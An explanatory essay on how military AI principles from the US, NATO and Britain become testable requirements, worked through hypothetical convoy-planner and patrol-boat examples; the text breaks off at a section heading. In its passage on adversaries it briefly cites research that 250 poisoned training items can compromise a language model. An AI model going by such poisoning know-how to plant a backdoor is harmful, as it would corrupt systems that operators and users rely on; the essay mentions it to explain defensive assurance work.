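# Applying AI safety principles to specific military systems

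## The principles and the military systems they have to fit

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to recognise objects in pictures, forecast equipment failures, fly aircraft, guide weapons, sort intelligence and draft documents. US Department of Defense officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that the department had reported 378 uses by February 2026. The GAO published the figure that October in *Artificial Intelligence*.

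Since 2020 the department, NATO and the British government have adopted short lists of principles for such software. A principle is a general statement of what AI should be like, such as "reliable", with no test attached. Engineers build to requirements, which are statements about one system that can be verified by test, inspection or analysis. Turning a principle into a requirement is hard because military systems differ so much, and because war brings its own legal duties and physical conditions.

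Two name changes can confuse readers of recent American documents. The Trump administration calls the Department of Defense the Department of War, although only Congress can change the legal name. In September 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) became the Super Intelligence Office. Vincent (2026) notes in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the new term does not mark a technical milestone or change existing regulations.

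### The American, NATO and British lists

The Pentagon adopted its five principles in February 2020, after the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory panel, had worked on them for 15 months. They apply to combat and noncombat uses alike. In substance, the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* lists them as follows:

- Responsible: people exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain answerable for developing, deploying and using AI.
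- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to reduce unintended bias.
- Traceable: the staff concerned understand the technology and how its makers built it, with methods, data sources and documentation open to audit.
- Reliable: each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life.
- Governable: the system does its intended job, with means to detect and avoid unintended consequences and to switch it off if it misbehaves.

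NATO adopted six principles in 2021. Five correspond closely to the American ones, and the sixth, lawfulness, commits members to develop and use AI in accordance with national and international law, including humanitarian and human rights law. NATO also pairs traceability with explainability, requiring the application itself to be suitably understandable, whereas the American text refers to what personnel understand. When NATO revised its strategy in July 2024, it kept all six principles and added plans for testing across the alliance and concerns about generative AI.

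The British Ministry of Defence published five principles in June 2022: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. Human-centricity, which has no American counterpart, requires the ministry to weigh a system's good and bad effects on people over the system's whole life. The British text doesn't list governability separately because it covers human control under responsibility.

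American officials knew in 2020 that the principles would achieve little on their own. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, then head of the Pentagon's AI centre, wanted contractors to explain how they would follow them, but told reporters "I'm not suggesting enforcement at the beginning", according to Nextgov's *DOD releases first AI ethics principles*. The department claims on an undated web page, CDAO's *Responsible AI*, that it deploys no AI out of line with the principles. The GAO's auditors found that practice was looser. Officials concede that AI weapons and projects do not always closely follow the department's guidelines, according to Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. As of February 2026, the office that oversees responsible use had filled three of its ten posts, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight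 office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*.

### The four properties of NSPM-11

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) contains another American list. In it, President Trump directed the military and the intelligence agencies to assure that all the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines reliability as the ability to "perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". Robustness is the ability to keep up "a level of performance under a variety of circumstances", even outside the intended operating conditions. Steerability is the ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues a given set of objectives. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to "take corrective action as needed".

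These words overlap with the 2020 principles but don't replace them; the GAO still describes the principles as the basis of the department's approach. The 2020 text limits testing to a system's defined uses, while robustness extends beyond them. The meaning of "bias" has also changed. The Pentagon's older concern was unintended bias of any kind, whereas the White House forbids agencies to "embed ideological bias". *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reported in October that the Pentagon had since issued guidance to its buyers on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Engineers still need the older meaning, because a vision model that overlooks trucks in desert paint has an unintended bias but not an ideological one.

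The Council on Foreign Relations analysis *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes the standard as precise. The vocabulary is precise, but each definition leaves open a detail that depends on the system: required by whom, under which conditions, at what level, for whose objectives, or how soon.

The principles have to fit military systems as different as a maintenance-prediction tool and a missile-defence battery. The tool uses sensor records and repair logs from aircraft to predict which part will fail, so that a mechanic can inspect it. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of PANDA, a system in which the US Air Force is developing such methods. The battery combines a radar, a control station and launchers. Its software sorts radar tracks into missiles, hostile aircraft and friendly aircraft, and its crew may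 have seconds to act.

| Property | Maintenance-prediction tool | Missile-defence battery |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Forecasts most failures days ahead without sending mechanics to too many sound parts | Stops incoming missiles within seconds and leaves friendly aircraft alone |
| Robust | Copes with a new climate or a harder flying schedule | Copes with jamming, decoys and larger salvos than planners expected |
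| Steerable | Commanders can cut maintenance on aircraft they expect to lose soon | Commanders can choose what to defend first when interceptors run short |
| Controllable | A supervisor reviews the forecasts and withdraws a bad one | The crew can halt one engagement in time without shutting down the battery |

The consequences of errors also differ. A false alarm from the tool leads to an unneeded inspection, and a missed fault may at worst lead to the loss of an aircraft. With the battery, both kinds of error can kill. A missed missile can hit the people below, and a false identification can lead to fratricide, an attack that hits one's own or allied forces. Setting the battery to fire more cautiously lowers the risk of fratricide but lets more missiles through.

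Even the meaning of "bias" has to be worked out for each system. Wood and colleagues point out that when a catastrophic failure destroys an aircraft, its data is often lost too, so the tool may learn least about the worst failures. This is a statistical bias, unrelated to gender or ethnicity, which NATO gives as examples in its text on bias mitigation.

### Kinds of military AI

Wood and colleagues mainly argue that nobody should criticise or regulate "AI" as such, because the word covers too many unlike things. They sort military uses into four loose groups: decision support, autonomous targeting, the optimisation of processes such as maintenance and refuelling, and bureaucracy. A slightly different division is convenient for the cases that matter most to safety.

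The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapon systems. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous one engages only targets or target groups that a human operator has selected. Neither definition depends on machine learning, and armed forces have had autonomous weapons for decades. Usage outside the directive is unsettled, and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* warns that people routinely conflate semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and lethal autonomous weapons.

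Decision-support systems propose, rank or summarise while a person formally decides. Some process intelligence. Software from the company Primer, for example, picks out place names and weapons in intercepted radio talk, then translates and summarises it. Others nominate targets. The typical danger is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. People also disagree about where decision support ends and weapons begin. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, proposes treating the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right.

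Vehicle autonomy is software that steers, navigates and avoids collisions. A drone can fly itself while a person makes every decision to shoot. Airbus has demonstrated autonomous refuelling of several uncrewed aircraft in one operation. Wood and colleagues think such systems raise mostly technical questions, along with the danger to civilian aircraft and people on the ground.

Militaries use language models, which are trained on large amounts of text to generate text, for staff work. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026) set out to give three million civilian and military personnel access to leading models through a service called GenAI.mil. Searching regulations with such a model is fairly safe, and the Pentagon's GAMECHANGER tool is mainly used for this. Drafting is riskier because a model may replace a legal term with an everyday synonym that has a different legal effect, and the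 mistake can end up in an order.

Wood and colleagues make their case best by comparing similar systems. Clearview AI's face recognition raises the familiar worry about ethnic bias and false matches. Primer's audio software raises hardly any worry about bias based on appearance, but it may flag a harmless local expression as suspect if its makers trained it on the wrong dialect. Likewise, the criticism that people rubber-stamp a machine's suggestions applies to software that nominates targets, but not in the same form to a missile that makes no suggestions.

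Those who make this argument accept that it has limits. An intelligence tool and a target-nominating tool can make exactly the same mistake, with only the stakes differing, and the context of use usually matters more than the system itself in deciding whether a use is permissible. The CSIS proposal adds that when several programs together form a chain from sensor to strike, examining each one alone can miss faults in how they connect. A criticism of one kind of system therefore has to be argued again for another, though it may well apply there too.

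### The law of targeting and the chain of command

People who attack with the help of any military system must obey international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict. Most states have accepted its targeting rules by joining the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified the protocol but accepts the core rules as binding customary law.

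The principle of distinction requires attackers to tell fighters from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, and fighters gain protection when they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. Under the protocol, an attacker who is unsure whether a person is a civilian must presume that they are. Recognising the outline of a rifle is therefore not enough for software to determine whether a person may be attacked, because that can depend on conduct that a single image does not show.

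Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The attack is judged by what the commander could reasonably have known beforehand, whatever the outcome. A program can estimate how many people a building holds and how far fragments will fly, but the law provides no formula for weighing those lives against the value of a bridge.

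Precautions in attack are the practical steps that go with both rules. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm, and give warning where circumstances permit. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. If a weapon flies for an hour after launch, someone must be able to call off the attack during that hour, or the weapon itself must be able to detect that circumstances have changed.

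Rules of engagement are orders from commanders on when, where and against whom their forces may use force. They can be stricter than the law but never looser, and they change with the mission. They may allow fire at any unidentified aircraft in a zone one week and require visual identification the next. Software that enforces the rules needs to change as quickly. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the German research institute fortiss, includes this enforcement logic among the things designers should be able to change without modifying the hardware.

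The chain of command is the line of people through whom authority passes. In the United States it runs from the President through the Secretary of Defense and the senior commanders down to the unit. The White House defines it as a "properly designated succession of individuals" who exercise authority, direction and control towards a lawful objective. A program is not an individual, so it cannot be a link in the chain. Commanders answer for what they order and, within limits, for crimes they should have prevented their subordinates from committing. The engineer who sets a detection threshold is usually outside the chain, but that choice affects every later engagement, so the people who buy and maintain a system need to be identifiable too. In November 2026 Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm to Vincent who directed the Maven Smart System, the department's flagship AI software for command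 and control.

### Conditions that civilian safety work seldom faces

Sofia and colleagues observe that civilian industries often work to dependability standards as demanding as military ones. They ask whether methods developed for cars and factories hold up under conditions those methods weren't designed for.

In war, an adversary looks for ways to make a system fail. A civilian engineer can often treat failures as accidents with a known frequency. If a camera misreads one road sign in a million, the risk may be tolerable. But an enemy who discovers that sign will put it everywhere, and the old frequency will no longer predict how often the camera fails. Civilian cybersecurity has the same problem, but most mechanical safety work does not. NATO expects states and other actors to exploit defects in its AI, and the attack can begin before a system enters service. Wood and colleagues cite research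 in which 250 poisoned items in the training data were enough to compromise a language model.

Representative data are also scarce. A carmaker can record ordinary traffic every day, but nobody can record the next war in advance. The data a model meets in use may therefore differ from the data it learned from, a problem engineers call distribution shift. South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile uses an algorithm trained on more than 800,000 image frames, which Wood and colleagues calculate would make between 3.7 and 9.25 hours of film. The comparison is a little unfair, because carefully chosen stills vary more than consecutive frames do. Still, we can't tell from the number of frames how many show smoke, camouflage or a damaged vehicle.

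Communications fail, often because of enemy action, so military engineers plan for links that are denied, disrupted, intermittent or limited. Many of the safeguards in the principles depend on a working link, since an operator cannot switch off a drone that no longer receives signals. Designers must therefore decide beforehand whether a system that loses its link will return, wait, crash harmlessly or carry on.

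Finally, doing nothing can cause harm. A self-driving car in difficulty can often pull over, but a missile-defence battery that shuts itself down leaves a town exposed. Its designers therefore look for graceful degradation, in which a damaged system continues with reduced functions. The Department of War extends this reasoning from combat to procurement. Its January 2026 strategy states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment is the match between what an AI system does and what people want from it. The strategy applies this judgement to the whole department, but the harm from delay varies by system. Waiting is clearly dangerous for a battery under fire, while a late maintenance tool leaves mechanics with the inspection schedule they already have.

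## How a principle is turned into a requirement

A project team turns a principle into a test through several decisions, each of which narrows what the principle can mean. The team first has to decide what purpose the principle serves in the particular use, and then what property the system must have to serve that purpose. It writes the property down as a requirement with a number or a yes-or-no condition, and decides what evidence would show that the system meets it. Finally, a named person has to answer for the result. A team that goes straight from "reliable" to an accuracy figure can end up measuring a property that doesn't serve the principle's purpose.

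### Two principles and a convoy planner

A hypothetical decision-support system plans routes for supply convoys. It combines road maps, drone pictures and soldiers' reports of mines and ambushes, then ranks three possible routes and shows them to a transport officer, who chooses one. The table shows two of the Pentagon's principles at each step of the chain. The figures are illustrative, and a real project would have to justify each one.

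| Step | Traceable | Governable |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | Relevant staff understand the technology and can audit its methods, data and documentation | The system does its intended job, detects and avoids unintended consequences, and has an off switch |
| Purpose in this use | The officer can check a route before anyone drives it, and investigators can find out what went wrong after an ambush | Nobody keeps following the planner once its advice has become unsafe |
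| Property | Staff can follow every ranking back to the reports, map edition and model version behind it | The planner warns of unfamiliar or suspicious inputs, and a commander can withdraw it |
| Requirement | The screen shows the source and age of every report used; auditors can reproduce at least 99 of 100 stored rankings | The planner flags at least 95 of 100 bad inputs and at most 5 of 100 good ones; it stops on every connected terminal within two minutes, and on any other after six hours without a link |
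| Evidence | Auditors who did not build the planner replay a random sample; officers try to spot routes that rest on outdated reports | Testers feed in false, missing and unfamiliar reports; the unit holds timed switch-off drills |
| Who answers | The programme manager for the records, the officer for the chosen route | The test director for the warning results, the unit commander for withdrawing the planner |

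The requirement depends on what traceability is for. Investigators need only a log file, but the officer also has to check a route beforehand, so the screen must show the sources and their age in a form that a tired person can read. The evidence includes a trial with officers because auditors could replay every ranking perfectly even if nobody in the unit noticed that a route was based on last week's reports.

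Governability involves a trade-off. A planner that flags more bad inputs will usually flag more good ones too, and officers who see too many false warnings stop reading them. If officers switch the planner off, the convoys still have to leave, so the unit must plan them by hand. A unit that has forgotten how to do this can't realistically use the off switch, so a full set of requirements would also cover manual planning.

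One requirement rarely covers a whole principle. *What is Responsible AI (RAI)?*, the guide to the DoD's Responsible AI Toolkit, gives the example of software that detects and tracks objects. To make it governable, the department suggests tools that estimate how competent the software is to judge a particular case, for instance by measuring its uncertainty or recognising inputs unlike its training data. According to the department, these tools meet only part of the principle's clause on detecting and avoiding unintended consequences. Deactivating the software needs separate requirements.

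Machine learning makes it harder to link a system requirement to the software that meets it. In ordinary software, engineers link each system requirement to a high-level software requirement (what the program should do), then to low-level ones (how it will do it), then to code and tests. They call these links traceability, a narrower idea than the principle of the same name. The British Ministry of Defence's directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) warns that machine learning often breaks the links at the low level. It therefore requires teams to show that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the intent of the high-level requirement. For example, the convoy planner may have no line of code that corresponds to "avoid roads with recent mine reports", so its makers would have to show that the training data included enough such roads and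 that the finished planner avoids them.

### Reading a principle by its purpose

Two teams may read different purposes into the same principle. *From AI Ethics Principles to Practices* (Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas, 2024) proposes a method for deciding what a principle requires in defence. It compares AI principles to constitutional principles, which are also short, general, unranked and liable to conflict. Judges can interpret a constitution by its exact words, its immediate context, what the legislators intended, how other courts have read similar texts, or its purpose.

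Taddeo and colleagues choose the last of these, the teleological reading. They argue that a principle's exact words and their immediate context can lead a reader away from its goal. No parliament enacted the AI principles, so there is no legislator's intention to recover, and there is no settled tradition of interpretation to compare. A teleological reader asks which values and rights a principle protects, then looks for an interpretation that protects them in practice. For the convoy planner, ten thousand pages that nobody can use might count as "auditable documentation" under a literal reading, but not under a teleological one.

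In this method, an ethics board independent of the defence institution interprets the principles. It would bring together experts in AI, military ethics and law with representatives of the armed forces, civil society, technology suppliers and organisations such as the International Committee of the Red Cross. Without an independent board, practitioners may pick whichever reading is most convenient, and institutions may push hard moral choices down to employees who lack the expertise and resources to make them, a practice the paper calls "ethics devolution". An independent board should also show staff that the institution's concern for ethics is more than superficial, and so encourage them to share it. Following the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, the board's members would commit to considering one another's interests rationally and look, through dialogue, for norms whose effects they could all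 accept as fair.

The board first divides a system's life into stages: procurement, design, development, evaluation, operation and retirement. It needs enough stages to avoid blind spots, but not so many that the guidelines become unwieldy. For each stage it lists the steps, the accountable party and the ethical risks. The board then interprets each principle at each step and writes requirements that a project must meet before it moves on. Under a principle of "justified and overridable uses", for example, a project leaving procurement might need an analysis of ethical risks with plans to reduce them, a cost-benefit analysis that shows military value and proportionality, and procedures that let people override the system.

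The last step is to resolve conflicts between principles, since one system may be more robust than another but less transparent. Borrowing from the legal theorist Robert Alexy, Taddeo and colleagues would have the board state a conditional order of precedence, which specifies the conditions under which each principle prevails. The board can express this order as a tolerance threshold, meaning how strictly a project must satisfy a requirement. For example, a supplier's refusal to disclose how it built a system creates the same gap in responsibility for a logistics program as for a weapon, but the weapon could do much more harm, so the board would allow it much less leeway.

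The method specifies who decides more clearly than what a system must do. Most of the sample requirements call for an analysis, and an inspector can confirm that one is on file without learning how often the system errs. Taddeo and colleagues leave verification to the institutions and describe their examples as hypothetical. Agreement on a threshold may also be impossible, since a humanitarian organisation and an arms supplier can argue in good faith and still differ. The ministry sponsored the research, and Taddeo sits on its ethics advisory board.

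### No principle contains an error rate

Suppose the convoy planner sends two of every thousand convoys down a road that soldiers have already reported as mined. The word "reliable" is too vague to settle whether that is acceptable. Two teams can cite the same principle, build systems that differ a thousandfold in safety, and both say they complied.

Taddeo and colleagues cite several critics who find AI principles too abstract to guide design, and a 2018 study in which McNamara and colleagues gave software developers and students ethical scenarios to judge. The answers of those who had seen a code of ethics did not differ significantly from the answers of those who had not. But the study tested whether reading a code changes people's judgement. A requirement works differently, because a system can fail it whatever its makers think. Civilian guidance also often lacks numbers. *Beyond accuracy*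 (2026) examined 37 British and EU documents on checking AI in public services and found that they call for testing and oversight but leave important choices about measures and thresholds to providers and public bodies.

The Pentagon leaves thresholds to its projects because it thinks they should be set by people who know how a system will be used. This is sensible, since a central office can't know how dangerous a particular road network is. But it means the project team sets the threshold for its own work, and a team that is behind schedule will be tempted to set it at the level the system already reaches. An outsider can limit this by approving the threshold before testing begins.

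Another way to set the number is to use the failure rate of whatever the AI replaces. MOD calls this principle "Globally At Least Equivalent" and suggests it where the existing performance targets are still acceptable. The ministry's example is route planning, where the risk of failure should be no greater than when a human planned the route. If human planners send two convoys in a thousand down mined roads, the software should send no more than two. Setting this limit requires records of human mistakes, which a unit may not have kept. Software that meets the limit can also do more harm than the human planners did. Their mistakes tend to differ, whereas one software fault can send every unit down the same road on the same day, where an enemy who has worked out the pattern can be waiting.

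The objection also applies more to some principles than to others. A planner without an off switch isn't governable, and one that keeps no records isn't traceable, whatever error rate anyone chooses. But the critics are right that the number for "reliable" has to come from outside the principle, from a judgement about how much harm is tolerable for how much benefit. The principle can only require someone to make that judgement. The American and British procedures differ mainly in who must make it and how firm the requirement is.

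### The Pentagon's Responsible AI Toolkit

In 2022 the US deputy secretary of defense issued the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway. It assigned offices across the department 64 "lines of effort" to build the tools, processes and resources for applying the five principles. The Responsible AI Toolkit followed in 2023. CDAO's *RAI Toolkit Executive Summary* calls it the cornerstone of the Pathway and a "minimum viable product", a first usable version. The toolkit combines assessment questions with a list of more than 70 software tools, most of them open-source.

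The assessment goes by the name SHIELD, after the initials of its six activities. For the convoy planner, they might run as follows:

- Set Foundations: the team identifies the relevant law, policy and possible harms, and writes short "statements of concern", such as "the planner may rank routes using outdated mine reports".
- Hone Operationalizations: it decides how to measure each concern, here perhaps by the share of rankings that rest on reports more than six hours old.
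- Improve & Innovate: it reduces the risk, for example by showing the age of each report on the screen.
- Evaluate Status: it measures whether the change worked.
- Log for Traceability: it checks that the documentation is in order and passes on what it learned.
- Detect via Continuous Monitoring: it watches for declining performance once units use the planner.

The statements of concern continue through all six activities, so a concern raised at the start should still be on the list when the system enters service. Some questions are labelled "gate", and a team should settle them before moving to the next stage. A shorter version of the toolkit contains little besides these gate questions.

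A RASCI matrix shows who is responsible, accountable, supporting, consulted or informed for each item, so the programme manager doesn't have to know everything or chase the right expert for each answer. In a large programme, the users identify a need and a requirements owner turns it into functional requirements. Acquisition staff turn those into performance specifications, and a development team builds the system. DoD also intends the toolkit for small teams, even teams of one, where the same person fills several roles. The matrix then still lists the tasks but no longer ensures that a second person checks the work.

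The toolkit is voluntary and has no legal or policy authority. Teams can use it to prepare for reviews that do have authority, including those for autonomous weapons. The department planned to supply some of the missing numbers in later versions by adding benchmarks and test measures for common uses.

Acquisition rules add few binding requirements. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) applies the department's software acquisition rules to a hypothetical targeting program. The core testing guidance lacks some AI-specific content, so the rules cover AI testing explicitly only if the program adds supplementary guidance from the CDAO. Program managers can therefore find most of what the job requires if they look for it, but those short of time may not.

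### Britain's JSP 936

Britain's procedure has more force. The Ministry of Defence (MOD) directive, Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, uses "must" for what staff are required to do and "should" for what is recommended. It covers uses from object recognition to language models in personnel work, but excludes public search engines, predictive text and office tools whose output carries little risk. The MOD judges compliance by how a system does its task, whatever the task is, and publishes no list of acceptable systems.

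A team rates each use by the likelihood and impact of its ethical risks, and the rating determines who must approve it. Minor and moderate cases stay within the main budget-holding organisation concerned. Major cases go to defence-wide oversight bodies, such as the committee that approves investments. Severe and critical cases go to the Second Permanent Under Secretary, a top civil servant, or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. Weapons and contentious uses get special attention.

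The rating measures the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended. This makes sense for a finished system, but early in development it rewards optimism, because a team that overrates its safeguards has them reviewed by a lower-ranking official.

Each of these organisations must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who ensures that every AI project there has proper assurance and that someone manages any trade-off between ethical risk and military need. When a system passes from development into use, the receiving organisation's officer must understand and accept the risk. Each year, the organisations' executive boards also send the Second Permanent Under Secretary a statement of ethical assurance, which must be backed by auditable evidence. A British team therefore needs a superior to sign, while an American team only has to fill in its own role matrix.

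JSP 936 also requires teams to analyse hazards and define performance targets for the conditions in which the system will work. The higher the risk from failure, the more confidence the evidence must give. Teams must keep training, test and verification data apart, and reserve the verification data for a separate team of checkers. If a system in service behaves outside acceptable bounds, its users must withdraw it until someone at the right level has reviewed it. The ministry forbids the use of AI where the difficulty of checking it poses too great a risk.

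The directive is less strict about explanation. The ministry accepts that people may be unable to explain an individual decision by a learned system, and relies on testing to establish the overall risk. An overall score shows how often the planner makes mistakes, but not whether a particular route is wrong, so the transport officer still needs to see the reports behind the route.

JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's AI directive, leaves much open. Staff must monitor performance "at an appropriate rate", but CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* points out that nobody has turned the phrase into concrete contract terms. Teams that can't meet a requirement may tailor it, provided they assess and manage the extra risk. In 2024 the ministry described the directive as an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many supporting tools did not exist yet. Its Defence AI Centre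 has since issued a practitioner's handbook, which the law firm Burges Salmon describes as an important indication of how the ministry expects suppliers to provide evidence. A June 2026 review by Cockburn and Farrow still found eight areas of difficulty, including how much evidence is enough. According to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, they consider the directive a foundation that needs better methods, guidance and organisational skills.

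### How far the American programme has got

Citing the GAO's October audit, Oliverio reports that 29 of the Pathway's 64 efforts were still incomplete by April 2026, about four years after it was published. The count is at best a rough guide to progress. The efforts differ in size, and GAO notes that one of the first to be finished was to name or hire a Responsible AI lead in each component (a military service or defence agency). This step makes later work possible but does not make any system safer by itself.

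A staff shortage at the CDAO held back further steps. In February 2026, only three of its ten Responsible AI posts were filled. The working council where the components were supposed to share problems and solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including guidance on generative AI. The council has resumed meeting but still has no charter defining its roles and responsibilities.

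The GAO's survey of ten components is better evidence of how principles become requirements than the 64 efforts, because it covers actual systems, while the efforts mostly concern the institutional arrangements around them. Each component answered for one selected AI use. Four said that none of their system's requirements matched the department's Responsible AI tenets, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output. Ten selected cases can't represent the department's 378, and some of the four may have had similar requirements under another name.

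The programme has also moved down the hierarchy, and the meaning of "Responsible AI" has changed. Until August 2025 the head of the CDAO reported directly to the deputy secretary. The office now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering. The January 2026 strategy then said that Responsible AI means using models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications, and it made model objectivity a primary criterion for buying them. Neither the definition nor the criterion specifies how an engineer can make a system traceable or governable.

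The GAO recommended that the CDAO define the council's roles, responsibilities and meeting schedule, and that it deal with the staffing needs. The department agreed with both, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog report on the audit. The GAO also asked Congress to consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations on similar AI matters.

Progress is slow because people disagree about whether such procedures are worth the time. The January strategy treats delay as the greater danger, and every assessment does take up hours of scarce staff time. "Responsible AI is not free", according to the ethics panel minutes published by Britain's Ministry of Defence (MOD 2024), and budgets have to allow for training, skills and technical assurance.

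Defenders of the procedures answer that uncertainty slows adoption more than the procedures do. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) attributes the slow adoption of military AI partly to unclear requirements, testing and acquisition, and predicts that clear and consistent requirements will do the most to speed it up. CDAO also rejects the "common objection" that responsible AI impedes fighters, arguing that fighters will use only what they trust. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Oliverio that responsible AI should count as "the same as operationally effective AI".

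These arguments are plausible, though several come from people who design or run such procedures. A fair test would compare how long similar projects take with and without the procedures. The GAO's interviews offer a little evidence for the defenders, since the lack of council meetings had not let officials work faster. Bot Mutiny reports that while the council was not meeting, Joint Staff officials had trouble coordinating their work under the Pathway, and Air Force officials building their own governance struggled to obtain practices from other components.

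## Operating environment and failure modes: the example of an uncrewed patrol boat

Engineers can't test whether a system is "reliable" until they know where it will work and how it could go wrong there. Suppose, for example, that a navy buys an unarmed, uncrewed patrol boat, seven metres long, to watch the approaches to a harbour. The boat travels at up to 25 knots, navigates by satellite, radar and cameras, and uses a learned vision model to distinguish ferries, fishing boats and swimmers. An operator ashore sees its pictures over a radio link and can order it to go somewhere, follow a vessel or stop. The navy wants it to be reliable, meaning here that it completes its patrols without hitting anything, and governable, meaning that the operator can redirect or stop it. All figures for this boat are illustrative.

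### The operating envelope

The team starts with the operating envelope, also called the operational design domain, which is the written list of conditions in which the boat should work. Civilian shipping now has a model for such lists. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for autonomous cargo ships (*Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*, 2026). The code is voluntary and excludes warships. A mandatory version should follow by July 2030, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew*.

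Under the code, an envelope covers the area of operation, traffic, radio coverage, environmental limits, the division of tasks between people and machines, and foreseeable breakdowns. The US Coast Guard's *Oversight of Unmanned, Autonomous and Remote-Control Operations* (2026) has a more practical checklist for port officers who review uncrewed vessels, which includes the distance to traffic lanes, the sensors on board and the procedure for lost communications. That guidance doesn't apply to government vessels either, but a navy can use the headings and add one for enemy action.

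| Condition | Limit for the patrol boat | Who can supply or correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Sea state | Waves up to 1.25 metres | Engineers measure the boat's handling; sailors know where the tide steepens the waves |
| Visibility | At least 1 kilometre | Engineers measure camera range; sailors know how fast fog arrives |
| Traffic | At most 15 vessels within 2 kilometres | Sailors know when the fishing fleet leaves and which boats carry no transponder |
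| Satellite navigation | Accurate to 10 metres, with gaps of up to 20 minutes | Engineers measure how far the boat strays without it; intelligence officers know where an enemy has disrupted it |
| Radio link | Delay under 1 second, with gaps of up to 10 minutes | Signallers know the dead spots and the hours of radio silence |
| Likely interference | Jamming up to a stated strength, and false satellite signals | Intelligence officers know what equipment the enemy has and how it is used |
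| Operator | One person for at most two boats | Sailors know how much one person can watch at night |

Much of the right-hand column is knowledge that a contractor can't get from a workshop or a data sheet. A sailor knows that the ebb tide runs against the wind at the harbour mouth and doubles the height of the waves, so the boat may not be safe there even when the forecast is for one-metre waves. A signaller knows that an antenna a metre above the water loses contact behind a headland, and that nearby warships sometimes forbid all transmissions. Intelligence about jammers may be secret, and if the programmers lack the clearance to read it, intelligence officers have to turn it into a limit that reveals less, such as "the boat keeps its course for 20 minutes under a jamming signal of this strength".

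The last row comes from a problem in the IMO code. If regulators approved a control centre for one ship and the owner adds a second ship, the regulators may have to review the assumptions behind the approval, even though neither ship has changed.

Under the IMO code, each autonomous system should detect whether it is inside its design domain, because a limit is of little use if nobody notices when the boat crosses it. A motion sensor can measure waves, and the radio can measure its own delay. False satellite signals are harder to detect because they produce a position that looks normal. The boat has to check that position against another source, such as the radar outline of the coast.

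The team must also avoid making the envelope too small. A boat that patrols only in calm, clear weather is easy to test, but if fog covers the harbour approaches on 40 days a year, an enemy can choose one of those days to come. The commander who depends on the patrols should therefore agree to the limits and arrange another patrol for days when conditions fall outside them.

### Searching part by part

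Once the team has written the envelope, it looks for failure modes, the specific ways the boat or the people using it can go wrong. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the team records each part's function, how it could fail, what would then happen to the rest of the boat and how anyone would notice. Many teams then score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiply the scores to decide what to fix first.

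Suppose the team scores a jammed rudder 9 for severity, 2 for likelihood and 2 for detection, a product of 36. A radio that loses messages gets 5, 8 and 3, a product of 120. The radio ranks first even though a jammed rudder is far more dangerous, so careful teams review every severe failure whatever its product. The team chooses an obvious remedy for the radio, which is to have the transmitter store each order and resend it until the boat confirms receipt.

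The vision model is also a part, and the team can list ways it might fail, such as overlooking a kayak or mistaking a buoy for a swimmer. But the likelihood column is hard to fill in, because the chance of missing a kayak depends on the light, the waves and the kayak's colour. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that FMEA suits hardware, where parts wear out at random and engineers can measure how often. Software failures are systematic, meaning that the same cause produces the same failure until somebody changes the design. Khlaaf also objects that examining parts one by one misses failures that arise from how they interact.

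### Searching command by command

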